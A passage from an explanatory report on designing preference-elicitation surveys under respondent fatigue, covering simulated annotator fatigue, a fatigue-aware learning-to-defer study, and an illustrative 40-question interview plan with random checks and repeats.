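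Mortágua assumed the fatigue and did not measure it. Simulated annotators got 2% worse after 50 labels and another 2% worse after every 20 more, counting labels from at most two consecutive work periods. Assuming 4% instead of 2% made the gains larger. The assignment system used the same rule, so it had every annotator's exact fatigue level. A simple rota might have done nearly as well, because each pair of work periods had only 408 items. Shared equally, that is about 14 per person, so nobody would have reached the 50-label threshold.

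A project can also hand work from tired people to a machine. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a system to decide whether a person or an AI model should classify each image, taking into account how many images the person has already handled. On a standard set of everyday images, its accuracy averaged 74.0% across different divisions of labour, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. On images of colon tissue, the figures were 84.1% and 83.2%.

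Zhang and colleagues also simulated fatigue, with accuracy rising during a warm-up and then falling. One test used a pattern measured in radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but applied it to simulated answers about colon tissue. They acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in how people tire and the greater fatigue caused by hard cases.

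Both methods suit tasks with a correct answer. When the aim is to learn one person's values, neither a less tired colleague nor an AI model can answer for that person, though letting a tired person stop is still useful.

### A plan for 40 questions

The plan below combines several of these designs for the kidney example, assuming a few hundred participants. It is illustrative and untested, and the proportions are a matter of judgment.

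| Questions | Practice | Adaptive | Random checks | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 5 to 16 | – | 8 | 4 | – |
| 17 to 26 | – | 8 | – | 2 |
| 27 to 40 | – | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 24 | 8 | 4 |

The practice questions differ at random between people, as does the first adaptive batch, which provides the split start. Each batch of eight covers all the features, and the program shuffles it with the checks and repeats from the same part of the interview. The program repeats the four early random checks, two in the middle and two near the end. Everyone answers all 40 questions, because a stopping rule would leave late answers only from the people whose weights were hardest to learn.

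The analyst discards only the practice answers, and can add the checks and repeats to the final estimate after using them for testing. If each check or repeat provides 60% as much information as an adaptive answer, the whole interview provides as much as about 31 adaptive questions, and the margin of error is about 13% wider than with 40 such questions. The next table shows how to read the results across all participants.

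| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights predict late random checks worse than early ones, and repeats switch equally in both directions | Fatigue | Shorten the interview or add a position term |
| Repeats on evenly divided questions switch mostly in one direction | A shared order effect or change of mind | Vary the order and ask people for their reasons |
| Final weights depend on the opening | Anchoring, or preferences that people formed while answering | Report a wider range for each person |
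| The weights fit the adaptive answers but predict random checks badly throughout | Misspecification | Use a more flexible model, or reweight the answers |

With 300 people, the random checks would provide 1,200 early answers and 1,200 late ones, enough to detect the fall from 80% to 74%. The repeats would reveal a difference of about 7 percentage points between the share of answers that change after a short gap and the share that change after a long one. For a single person, the checks are only a rough guide, because someone who clicks at random will match six or more of the eight predictions 14% of the time.

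At the pace of the kidney study, a respondent could finish the whole plan in one short sitting. Chatbot responses take longer to compare, so a designer might spread the three adaptive batches over three days. If each comparison takes several minutes, most projects would have to ask each person far fewer questions and run the checks on a separate group.
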